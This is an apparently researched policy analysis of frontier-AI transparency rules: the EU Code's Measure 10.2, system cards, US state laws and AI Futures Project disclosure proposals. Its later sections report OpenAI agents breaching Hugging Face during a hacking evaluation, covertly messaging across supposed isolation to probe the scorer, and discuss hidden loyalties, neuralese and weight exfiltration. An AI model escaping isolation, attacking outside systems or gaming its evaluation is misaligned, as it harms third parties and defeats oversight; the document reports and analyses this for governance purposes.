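Two other outside groups have their own headings in the card. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, contributed to the chapters on alignment and monitoring, and Apollo Research, a research organisation, contributed to the alignment chapter. The company decided what went into the card, but under the Code it can't stop evaluators from publishing their own findings.

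OpenAI says it encrypts the saved copies of the model and monitors every task in which the model uses tools, with alerts to staff who can stop the work. A model must also pass alignment tests before employees can use it. OpenAI introduced some of these controls after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it paused work that didn't comply with them. It now also monitors for misbehaviour when customers use the model with tools.

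The card has much less on how OpenAI made the model, with only about a page on data and training. According to that page, OpenAI used diverse datasets, filtered them to reduce personal information, and trained the model to reason by rewarding good results. A competitor would learn almost nothing from this. Only the AI Office should get a fuller account.

OpenAI kept changing the card after launch, and its change log has six entries for September. On 9 September it added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable. On 22 September it corrected health scores that a badly configured test had distorted, and added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added another appendix, on always-on agents called dots. The log shows that a score has changed and why, which is more than Measure 10.2 requires.

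The launch overview, the change log and the opening chapters on training and internal deployment don't mention the Code.

### Thin, late and missing cards

Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of a card with little detail. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and published the card 22 days later, on 16 April. The six-page card contained little about safety testing and didn't mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, so readers had little basis for judging how the company had tested for severe risks.

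Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model was generally available. But anyone could already use the model. The same problem affects Gemini 4 Carbon, because a company that releases a model in stages can choose which stage counts as the launch.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians responded to the delay by signing an open letter that accused Google of breaking the transparency promise it had made at the Seoul summit. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card and a separate report on the tests under its Frontier Safety Framework.

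xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. The company signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter on 31 July and published a card dated 20 August, 42 days after the launch. For Grok 4.1, in November 2025, it published a card on the day of release. Public criticism and the Code could both have contributed to the improvement, and the dates alone don't settle which mattered more.

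OpenAI also has a mixed record. It launched Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web sources, on 2 February 2025 and published the system card 23 days later. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying the model was not at the frontier. The Code's exemption for similarly safe or safer models rests on similar reasoning, but OpenAI didn't have to prove to anyone how GPT-4.1 compared with other models.

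The card OpenAI published for GPT-5.4 Thinking in 2026 didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro. One card might be enough if a Pro version is the same model with more computing time, but extra computing time can also make a model better at dangerous tasks. It would have helped if the card had explained why its results also apply to Pro.

### How independent measures rate disclosure

The broadest measure of how well anyone reports tests of AI models comes from *Evaluation Cards* (2026). Reuel, Chim and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on good practice and interviewed 12 practitioners to decide what a test report should include, then applied these criteria to more than 100,000 published scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Reuel was also one of the vice-chairs who drafted the Code.

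In 96.5 percent of cases, at least one piece of basic information needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the wording of the prompt or the limit on the length of the answer. The median benchmark had only 10.7 percent of the documentation in the researchers' scheme, partly because they asked for a lot and few existing reports were written with their scheme in mind.

Where developers and outsiders had both reported the same test, outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of the information needed to repeat it and developers supplied none. In 98.2 percent of cases, only one party had tested a given model on a given benchmark, so no comparison was possible. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold in about half the cases.

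These figures cover all kinds of tests, including mathematics and coding, and many developers with no connection to the Code. They suggest that even when a model card reports many scores, an outsider may be unable to repeat any of the tests, but they don't show that the safety results in OpenAI's or Anthropic's cards are wrong.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators covering topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. The average fell partly because the researchers had changed some indicators, which made the test harder, and added companies.

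IBM and xAI have both signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so signatories were at both ends of the ranking. The index is also a poor measure of compliance with Measure 10.2, because a company could publish a thorough account of its safety tests and still lose many points for secrecy about data.

Experts grade companies on their safety practices for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI and Meta each got a D.

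Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*, one of the index's evidence sheets, lists "No information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI on whether they had a framework for reporting serious incidents. Yet OpenAI had told the institute in the survey that it had incident response plans and had already withdrawn a faulty update. The lack of a public framework was a failure of disclosure, but it was poor evidence about what OpenAI did in practice.

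### Why a missing document does not prove a breach

A missing or late public summary does not necessarily breach the Code. In 2025, the model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came out 22 and 42 days after the models, respectively. Both models were released before the EU duties began, so their developers still have time to comply. Even for a newer model, a delay of that length would not clearly break Measure 10.2, which sets no deadline.

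Other models may fall outside the measure, as Mistral Large 4 would if it does not pose systemic risk as the law defines it. A company that first offers a model only to selected organisations outside the EU has not yet placed it on the EU market.

Where the measure applies, a company can argue that a summary wasn't necessary or that the model was exempt. Outsiders can sometimes check a claim of exemption against published test results. For instance, OpenAI could hardly claim that GPT-6.2 Sol is as safe as GPT-6 Astra on cyberattacks after reporting that Sol succeeded in 50.5 percent of attempts on the Chrome test and Astra in 31.5 percent. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders usually can't tell whether its model qualifies for the exemption.

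Information about a model may also appear in another model's card. In September 2026, GPT-6 Luna had no separate card under that name, because its information was in an appendix to Astra's card.

The case for a breach would be strongest if a signatory sold a model in the EU that was clearly more capable than its predecessors and, months later, had published nothing about the model's risks in any document, whatever its title.

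A system card doesn't prove compliance either. If OpenAI relied on a card that left out harmful manipulation, a risk the Code requires every signatory to assess, it would have to explain why only the company and the AI Office needed to know what it had found about that risk.

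## How much of this publication is due to the Code?

Probably not much of this publication is due to the Code. Leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards before August 2025, and since January 2026 California has required the largest of them to do so. The clearest sign of the Code's influence is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI describes as a summary under the Code. The Code may also explain why Google and Anthropic now cover harmful manipulation.

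### What developers published before the Code

METR proposed the idea of a safety policy for frontier models in 2023, and companies began publishing such policies that September. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more have since joined them. METR's first survey, in August 2024, covered three policies, and by December 2025 there were twelve.

The Seoul pledge probably did more than the Code to spread the practice of publishing frameworks, because it came first and included an explicit commitment to publish. It was voluntary, though, and at least eight of the twenty companies still had no published policy 19 months later. Its effect is also hard to separate completely from the Code's. The first draft of the Code came out in November 2024, so a company that published a framework in early 2025 could have had both in mind.

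*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best baseline for what companies published without a legal duty. (Stelling also led the study behind SaferAI's scores.) The researchers searched public documents, such as frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to each measure under the 16 safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft. They covered more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

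The study appeared on 11 July 2025, the day after the final Code and three weeks before the EU duties began. It used only public documents. That would be a weakness in a study of how safely companies behave, but it is an advantage here because companies had already published every passage in the study. The Code therefore isn't needed to explain a similar passage in a 2026 framework.

This was a low bar, though, because a passage can be relevant to a measure and still fall far short of it, and the researchers said they were not judging compliance. Even if five companies out of more than a dozen published something relevant to a given measure, most may have published nothing on it. The study is therefore good evidence that the Code's demands had precedents, but weak evidence that any one company would have met them unprompted.

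### Three American laws

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says almost the same. Legislators have an interest in making a new duty look light, but their account agrees with the mapping study.

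New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced much of the Act with text from California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the two laws now cover the same models. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes as largely modelled on the other two.

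The table compares these laws with Measure 10.2.

| | Measure 10.2 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Signatories with a systemic-risk model, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; frameworks and risk summaries only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
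| About the company | A summary of the Framework | A framework covering ten subjects | The same ten subjects, "in detail" | The same ten subjects, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly outside audit |
| About each model | A summary of the Model Report | A transparency report summarising risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | As in California | As in California, with machine-readable summaries |
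| When | If and insofar as necessary, with no deadline; similarly safe or safer models are exempt | Report before or at deployment; framework changes within 30 days, with reasons | As in California | As in California; audit report within 30 days of receipt |
| Permitted redactions | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safety or security measures | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law; the company must describe and justify them | As in California | As in California |
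| Maximum penalty | None for the measure itself | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| Start | August 2025 for new models; enforcement of the AI Act from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Both the Code and the state laws use the word "necessary", but the Code applies it to publishing and the state laws apply it to redacting. A signatory must publish a summary only if publishing is necessary, while the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish and lets it withhold only what it is necessary to redact. A large developer that publishes nothing has therefore broken California law, but someone would have to show that a summary was necessary before a signatory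 that publishes nothing could be found in breach of the Code.

California's rule also makes it easier to tell when a document is late. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google first gave Gemini 4 Carbon to organisations that defend against cyberattacks. If they received it mainly to use in their work, the report was due then rather than at the release to subscribers.

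California's rules are less specific about what a report must contain than about when it must be published. A company summarises the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so it has little to summarise if the framework calls for few. It also need only describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects. New York requires companies to do this "in detail", which may be an attempt to get more information from them.

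The maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of any large developer's annual revenue, because only companies with more than $500 million in revenue count as large. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists among the changes to the bill that the maximum was cut from $10 million. Another change removed the requirement to publish assessments of risks from internal use. Companies now send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. California's legislators, like the Code's drafters, therefore required less publication than they had first proposed, but they kept an unconditional duty to publish for models that reach customers.

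Illinois goes furthest by requiring a yearly audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees the unredacted versions of what the company publishes and reports on whether it has substantially complied. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois and New York duties start too late to explain anything companies had to publish in 2025 or 2026, though a company could have prepared for them early.

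### Three tests of the published record

A document is more likely to be due to the Code if it was first published after August 2025, if it cites the Code as a reason, or if its content changed after that date in a way that fits the Code.

| Document | Older than August 2025? | Law given as a reason | Later change that fits the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | None known | None known |
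| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes | None known | None known |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Yes, in earlier versions | None known | A threshold for harmful manipulation |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | No, December 2025 | California's law "and other regulatory requirements" | Harmful manipulation, in the July 2026 description |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | No, May 2026 | The Code and California's law | The whole document is new |
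| System cards | Yes, as a practice | The Code is absent from the GPT-6 Astra card's overview | None clear |

System cards and the best-known frameworks predate the Code, so neither originated with it. The Code's drafters already treated system cards as common practice in December 2024. Meta publishes both kinds of document without having signed the Code, so companies evidently have other reasons to publish.

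The two newer frameworks were written at least partly for legal reasons. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework four months after the EU duties began and only weeks before California's SB 53 took effect, which suggests that SB 53 was the immediate cause. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework appeared in May 2026, which fits neither date well, but parts of it can be traced to one jurisdiction or the other. Its promise of a public changelog within 30 days matches SB 53 and goes beyond the Code, while the passage that gives the board of OpenAI's Irish company oversight of systemic risk makes sense only for the EU.

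A legal label shows that a company uses a document to meet a duty, but the company might have published the same text without that duty. Once OpenAI had to publish a framework for California, also calling it a summary under the Code took almost no extra effort.

Changes in content are more informative if they concern something the Code requires and California doesn't. The best marker is harmful manipulation, which is one of the Code's four compulsory risks. California's SB 53 deals with "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A campaign to manipulate voters would normally fall outside this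 definition.

The strongest signs that the Code changed what companies publish are the coverage of manipulation in Google's and Anthropic's frameworks. Version 3.0 of Google's framework, which includes a threshold for manipulation, is dated 22 September 2025, ten weeks after the Code came out and a week before SB 53 became law. One blog gives a later date, but METR's December 2025 listing of the version rules that out. Anthropic's framework covered manipulation by July 2026.

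The coverage of manipulation in some frameworks is still not very strong evidence that the Code influenced what companies publish. NVIDIA hasn't signed the Code, but its framework also lists persuasion and manipulation as a potential risk. OpenAI had a threshold for persuasion well before the Code existed and later dropped it. Among the signatories, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI did not cover manipulation in the frameworks METR surveyed. If the Code strongly influenced published content, more signatories would probably have covered it.

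Forecasts of higher risk tiers are a second possible sign of the Code's influence, since the Code requires them and SB 53 does not. But OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains no such forecasts.

Companies now publish system cards more promptly. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each published a card at least three weeks late, whereas the GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 cards came out on launch day. California's SB 53 requires publication by launch and the Code doesn't, so SB 53 is the better explanation for 2026. It can't be the only one, because xAI published the Grok 4.1 card on launch day in November 2025, when SB 53 had passed but was not yet in force.

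The Code should matter most for developers that California's law doesn't fully cover. A model trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model in California. A developer with a larger model but less than $500 million in revenue has to publish only basic facts in California, such as the release date and intended uses. If such companies began publishing risk summaries, the Code would be the obvious cause. None is known to have done so. Mistral may be in this group, but its silence has too many possible explanations to be evidence for or against the Code's influence.

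### Could the Code work indirectly?

A defender of the Code could say that these tests don't measure its indirect effect on publication. The Code requires companies to write a Framework and Model Reports for the AI Office. A company that has written these can shorten and publish them with little extra work, even if Measure 10.2 never applies.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework fits this account, since OpenAI says the framework summarises a fuller document. The account doesn't fit system cards, because companies were publishing long cards before anyone owed the AI Office a Model Report. They may well have built the confidential reports from material they already had for the cards.

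The argument leaves out two problems with publishing even a finished report, as did the coalition's claim in July 2025 that publication would be a small burden. Publication may disclose valuable secrets, and critics or regulators may later use a company's statements against it. SB 53 adds to the second risk by punishing materially false or misleading public statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

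If finished reports did lead to publication, the public documents should by now contain material that companies produce mainly because of the Code, such as forecasts of when models will reach higher risk tiers. The frameworks show little sign of this. The Code may have had more effect on outside evaluation, which it requires in most cases. California's SB 53 only requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators were involved. So when a card describes an outside test, the Code may be part of the reason the company arranged the test, and SB 53 may be part of the reason the company disclosed it.

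The Code could also gain force through Californian law, which requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". METR cites this clause in its template for a safety framework, which aims to satisfy both the Code and SB 53. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025). If a company copies a promise from the Code into that framework and breaks it, California could arguably fine the company, although the Commission probably could not. OpenAI uses one document for both purposes, so this may already apply to some of its EU commitments.

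METR's template also shows how quickly the rules of the Code and SB 53 merge. In the August 2025 overview, the company promises summaries of the Framework and Model Reports "as necessary", following the Code. METR revised the template in November to cover SB 53, and in the new overview the company promises the summaries "to enable public accountability", with no condition. A company that adopted the November wording would be promising more than Measure 10.2 requires.

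### What outsiders cannot determine

No signatory is known to mark which passages of its framework come from the Code and which from SB 53, though METR's November template does. Without such marks, outsiders can tell which one a passage comes from only when one requires it and the other doesn't. Most of the published material concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which the Code and SB 53 both cover.

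Outsiders also cannot see whether the AI Office has privately asked a company to publish something. Such a request could have led to a fuller system card that looks voluntary. It is equally possible that companies decided Measure 10.2 never applied to them and published for other reasons.

There is also no good comparison group. The companies that signed the Code are largely the ones that made promises in Seoul, do business in California and had the most practice at publishing. Meta is the only major developer known to have refused to sign, and it faces most of the same pressures. The Code and SB 53 arrived within three months of each other, so even a sudden improvement in late 2025 would be hard to attribute to either one.

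## What do the authors of AI 2027 want developers to disclose, and why?

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 that describes, month by month, how AI could develop over the next few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each step was the group's best guess at what would happen next. In the scenario, the strongest systems work inside a company while the public knows little about them. It ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

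Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced AI 2027, want developers to tell the public about such systems before release. Since 2024, their demands have grown from notice that a capability exists to disclosure of nearly all of a company's research.

### Three proposals

Kokotajlo and Dean Ball proposed four measures in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Ball, who did not co-write AI 2027, was then a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center and later joined the White House science office, according to a note in Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). He and Kokotajlo had disagreed about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, and they offered transparency as something both sides could support. Each measure could become law or a voluntary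 commitment.

Kokotajlo went further in the AI Futures Project's April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He asked chief executives to promise not to train AGI in secret, and proposed public reporting that would make it hard to break that promise unnoticed.

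The most radical proposal came in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, recommends "total research transparency". Tremlett (2026) credits *AI 2040* to Larsen, Dean, Lifland, Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that he wrote some of the text but chose not to be listed as an author.

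| Proposal | What developers would disclose | When | To whom | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Kokotajlo, 2024 | The fact that a model has a new and major capability | When the developer first observes it | The public, possibly through a US government institute | How the developer achieved it, and possibly the developer's name |
| Ball and Kokotajlo, 2024 | Training goals, or a model specification | No date given | The public | None stated |
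| Ball and Kokotajlo, 2024 | Safety cases, including for internal models | No date given | The public and scientists | Redactions, for instance of intellectual property |
| Ball and Kokotajlo, 2024 | Violations of the law and extreme risks, which employees could report under legal protection | When an employee reports them | Not specified | As in the final version of SB 1047 |
| Kokotajlo, 2025 | The best internal scores on all capability measures of interest | Once a model reaches agreed benchmark scores | The public | None stated |
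| Kokotajlo, 2025 | Monitored access to models for safety research | While the company is still using the models internally | At least 10,000 outside researchers | The model weights |
| Kokotajlo, 2025 | A safety case and supporting documents | Kept up to date | The public, which may comment | None stated |
| AI 2040, 2026 | Nearly all research, including code, algorithms and experiments | Almost immediately | Everyone | Model weights, some training data and settings, and customers' conversations |

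A developer could comply with the 2024 measure on capabilities by publishing one sentence. Ball and Kokotajlo would let each company define a major capability in its own safety plan, so a company with vague thresholds might never have anything to report. They also suggested that the institute could keep the company's name secret, but that would be hard because so few companies work at the frontier.

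The TIME article gives three reasons for publishing model specifications. Users can tell whether a model's odd behaviour is intended, and researchers can collect and study the unintended cases. Problems in the specification itself are also more likely to be found, as with open-source code. The most important reason, according to the article, is democratic: people deserve to know what goals and principles developers are training powerful systems to follow.

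Ball and Kokotajlo would have companies write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It would explain how a model will pursue its intended goals, or at least why it won't cause a catastrophe. No regulator would have to approve the document. Readers would have to judge the argument themselves, so the measure's value depends heavily on how much the company redacts.

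In his 2025 version, Kokotajlo adds that companies should welcome comments on the safety case and let their employees criticise it in public without vetting what they say. He places the proposal between secrecy and open-sourcing. The public would know what the latest systems can do, and scientists could study them, but terrorists wouldn't get the weights (the models' parameters).

Under total research transparency, developers would train models in shared, monitored data centres, where anyone could buy computing time, run experiments on unfinished models and read the results of other people's experiments. The AI Futures Project proposes this as part of a verified agreement between the United States and China. Its authors put the chance of that plan or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox. It would therefore be unfair to read the 2026 plan as a list of what they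 expect one company to publish on its own now.

Their ideas for the next few years are more modest. An online summary of *AI 2040* describes an imagined "AI Transparency Act of 2027", under which companies report model specifications and limit the gap between the models they use internally and those they release. In his interview, Kokotajlo also lists whistleblower protection as a useful intermediate step.

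*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh for the AI Futures Project, proposes a joint committee of Congress that could subpoena company leaders, including for confidential information. The post isn't the group's official position, although Marsh writes that most of its staff tentatively agree with him. So people close to the project also see confidential disclosure as useful, at least to a legislature.

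Organizations outside the project also support some of these demands. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to require transparency about model specifications, incidents and how developers manage risks from automated AI research. The America First Policy Institute wants companies to publish specifications and evaluation results, partly so that parents can make informed choices.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* also supports public safety frameworks and system cards. But its proposed minimum standards would require a card when a company deploys a new model or adds a substantial capability, whereas Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with the period before then.

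### Do outsiders catch what insiders miss?

Kokotajlo starts from a prediction that AI companies will become more secretive as they approach AGI. In 2025 he guessed that a frontier capability typically existed for about three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expects company leaders to lengthen that gap because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. Automated research also needs fewer people, so fewer could leak. He says he could be wrong, for example if AGI has to learn from millions of conversations with customers.

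If Kokotajlo is right, a few dozen people will be responsible for judging whether the most powerful system in the world is trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials will read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. These people have strong incentives to believe they haven't been reckless. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that its overseers believe is aligned.

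Publication would bring in more readers, and Kokotajlo estimates in the AI Futures Project essay that it would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking safety cases and studying the models. If each reader independently had a 1 percent chance of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that everyone would miss it would fall from about 74 percent with 30 readers to about 5 percent with 300.

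Real readers are less independent than that, since many have the same training and make the same assumptions. But employees of one company probably share more assumptions than a mixed public does, which is also a reason to include outsiders. A larger problem is that 3,000 readers will do no better than 30 at finding a flaw in a passage the company has redacted or in a test it never ran.

Some direct evidence comes from METR's work on its Frontier Risk Report, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, one of METR's evaluators described how, for months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the information behind the report. When the group could talk to a wider range of peers, "a whole host of new considerations and framings" came up.

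These were already specialists from outside the companies, and they still benefited from more readers. This is one person's account, however, and the evaluator doesn't say whether the new considerations changed any conclusion about risk. The evaluator also audits AI companies for a living and has an obvious interest in more access, but admitting that a small expert group had missed things is hardly self-serving.

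### The Hugging Face reports

The best recent test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's platform during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and the research organisation Redwood published reports on the breach.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR also found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and to care less about stealing the answers.

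Hugging Face, an outsider, disclosed the breach before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, which fits Kokotajlo's premise. But Hugging Face knew about the breach because it was the victim, and no safety document had helped it. Society will learn about failures late if it relies on victims to report them.

The August reports are evidence that outside investigators are useful, but weaker evidence that they catch errors insiders miss. OpenAI published its own account the same day, so outsiders can't easily tell which findings it would have reached alone. An independent account of the motive is still valuable, because a company has a reason to prefer the most harmless explanation of its own failure.

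The investigators were also a few specialists, and METR needed non-public records to study the agents' messages and reasoning. So the case supports giving selected experts deep access at least as much as it supports publishing everything. Publication helped afterwards because any developer could read about the message board and check whether its own isolated agents had found a way to communicate.

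The reports don't establish whether earlier disclosure could have prevented the breach. A public safety case for the evaluation would have let outsiders ask how OpenAI knew that the agents were isolated, and perhaps someone would have. But the people who designed the test presumably thought about isolation too, and an outsider might not have thought about it any better.

### Is confidential reporting enough?

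If selected experts can do so much, it might seem enough for a regulator to receive full confidential reports and have the power to hire such experts. That would provide most of the scrutiny without revealing anything to competitors or criminals. The EU's system leans this way, since the AI Office receives far more information than the public does.

In the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the AI Futures Project argues that if officials can't share what they know, they depend on the companies they regulate, because the only experts they can consult about the latest systems work for those companies and have a serious conflict of interest. Letting academics and rival companies see the information helps, because competitors have a strong incentive to point out recklessness. But the government still has to choose the right experts, and rival companies may share a bias against industry-wide rules.

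The METR evaluator complains that METR was limited in what it could ask. It had to show in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was closely connected to the risk that a model would act against its developers' intentions. It could ask about dangers it had already thought of, but it couldn't make open-ended requests, such as for a detailed description of a company's training process. A friend compared this to inspecting a building's security without blueprints by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

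That is a good argument against relying on voluntary audits, but a weaker one against relying on the AI Office, because the Code entitles the Office to a description of the training method and the Office can legally demand more. Still, the AI Office can't by itself test an idea that none of its staff or advisers has had. So confidential reporting works best for known risks, and the advantage of publication is clearest when nobody yet knows what to ask.

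### Does public knowledge limit power?

Kokotajlo's other main premise is political. He argues that if the secret system turns out to be perfectly obedient, the few people in charge of it could use it to take over the American government, or give in to smaller temptations. For example, they might ask it how to avoid prosecution for reckless decisions they made earlier.

He doubts that a confidential report to the White House would prevent this. He predicts that a president who has known the secret from the start will see a whistleblower as a traitor and will lack the expertise to judge the safety case. Outside experts could help, but consulting each one would add to the risk of a leak.

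The 2026 plan also warns of secret loyalties, hidden goals that make an AI serve whoever trained it. Someone would have to insert these goals during training, so public training records would leave evidence. Government auditors might miss a secret loyalty because they are overworked, or ignore it because they share the company's politics.

One objection is that knowing about an abuse doesn't stop it. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, and claims only that a wider range of people would inform those decisions. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) identifies a similar "outcome gap" in rules on disclosing training data, since a company can comply fully without changing the behaviour that harms people.

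The reply is that courts, legislators, voters and customers do have power, but can act only on what they know. Judges can't assess whether a regulator is punishing a company for its politics or for real violations if both sides' evidence is secret. This seems right, but it assumes that those institutions still work and can act quickly enough, and they may not in a crisis that lasts a few weeks.

This premise is a better reason for publication than the one about errors, because adding experts who review the reports in confidence can't solve the problem if the government receiving those reports is part of it. It is a weaker reason in the EU, because the AI Office and an American developer answer to different governments. A conspiracy between them is harder to imagine than one between the developer and the White House.

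### Rivals and dangerous details

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness. He thought that announcing progress would make competitors race harder, and that whoever cut the most corners would win. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not progress is announced. He expects the Chinese government to find out anyway, and points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

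This answers the worry about China better than the worry about smaller competitors, which don't have intelligence services. Those competitors would learn something even from a bare notice that a capability exists, because a company can better decide where to spend its money once it knows what is possible. They would learn much more from a detailed safety case. Ball and Kokotajlo would limit what competitors learn by letting companies keep their methods secret and redact their safety cases.

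The 2026 plan gives up most of that protection. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Estimated leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | American and Chinese auditors, with redacted reports for the public | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or communicate with the outside | About 14% |

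The AI Futures Project calls these figures very rough and says its members aren't security experts. If the figures are about right, almost half of the progress would still leak under filtered transparency, because researchers go home with ideas in their heads. Full publication would leak about another 20 percentage points. The group accepts the extra leakage because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects using leaked algorithms.

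It also claims that requiring every company to publish its methods would improve safety. Many researchers value being able to read a model's reasoning, yet each company has a motive to develop "neuralese", reasoning in a form people can't read, in case a competitor does so first. If all companies had to publish, neuralese would bring no lasting advantage, and they would have less reason to risk developing it. The argument depends on every company publishing, because a company that published alone would lose its lead and its competitors would still have the same reasons to race.

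The METR evaluator would like to see the plan happen but acknowledges that it would nearly wipe out the companies' enormously valuable intellectual property and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The evaluator expects that the world will probably have to settle for outside auditing.

Other details are dangerous whoever reads them. An honest safety case has to discuss how safeguards could fail, and an attacker could use that discussion. Redaction is the obvious way to handle such details, but the TIME article mentions it mainly in connection with intellectual property. The 2026 plan withholds "a small amount of other sensitive information", but has no clear rule for cases such as experiments that show how a model helps to design a pathogen. These proposals would need such a rule to be workable.

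To protect model weights, the plan limits all traffic out of a research data centre to about one megabyte per second and publishes a copy of everything that leaves. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that stealing a model's weights over the network would take decades. That seems too optimistic unless the weights are huge. At that rate, a hypothetical ten-terabyte model would take less than four months to steal, though the thief would need the whole connection and would have to hide the weights in traffic that anyone could inspect.

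### Less testing and emptier reports

A duty to publish bad results gives companies a reason not to look for them. The 2024 proposal is vulnerable to this because its duty to inform the public begins when a company observes a new capability, so a company that tests late or half-heartedly will observe less and have less to disclose.

The AI Futures Project lists "safety theater" among the main disadvantages of its own plan and doesn't directly respond to the problem. Companies might avoid research on how their models misbehave because they couldn't hide the results. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and other companies would see those results.

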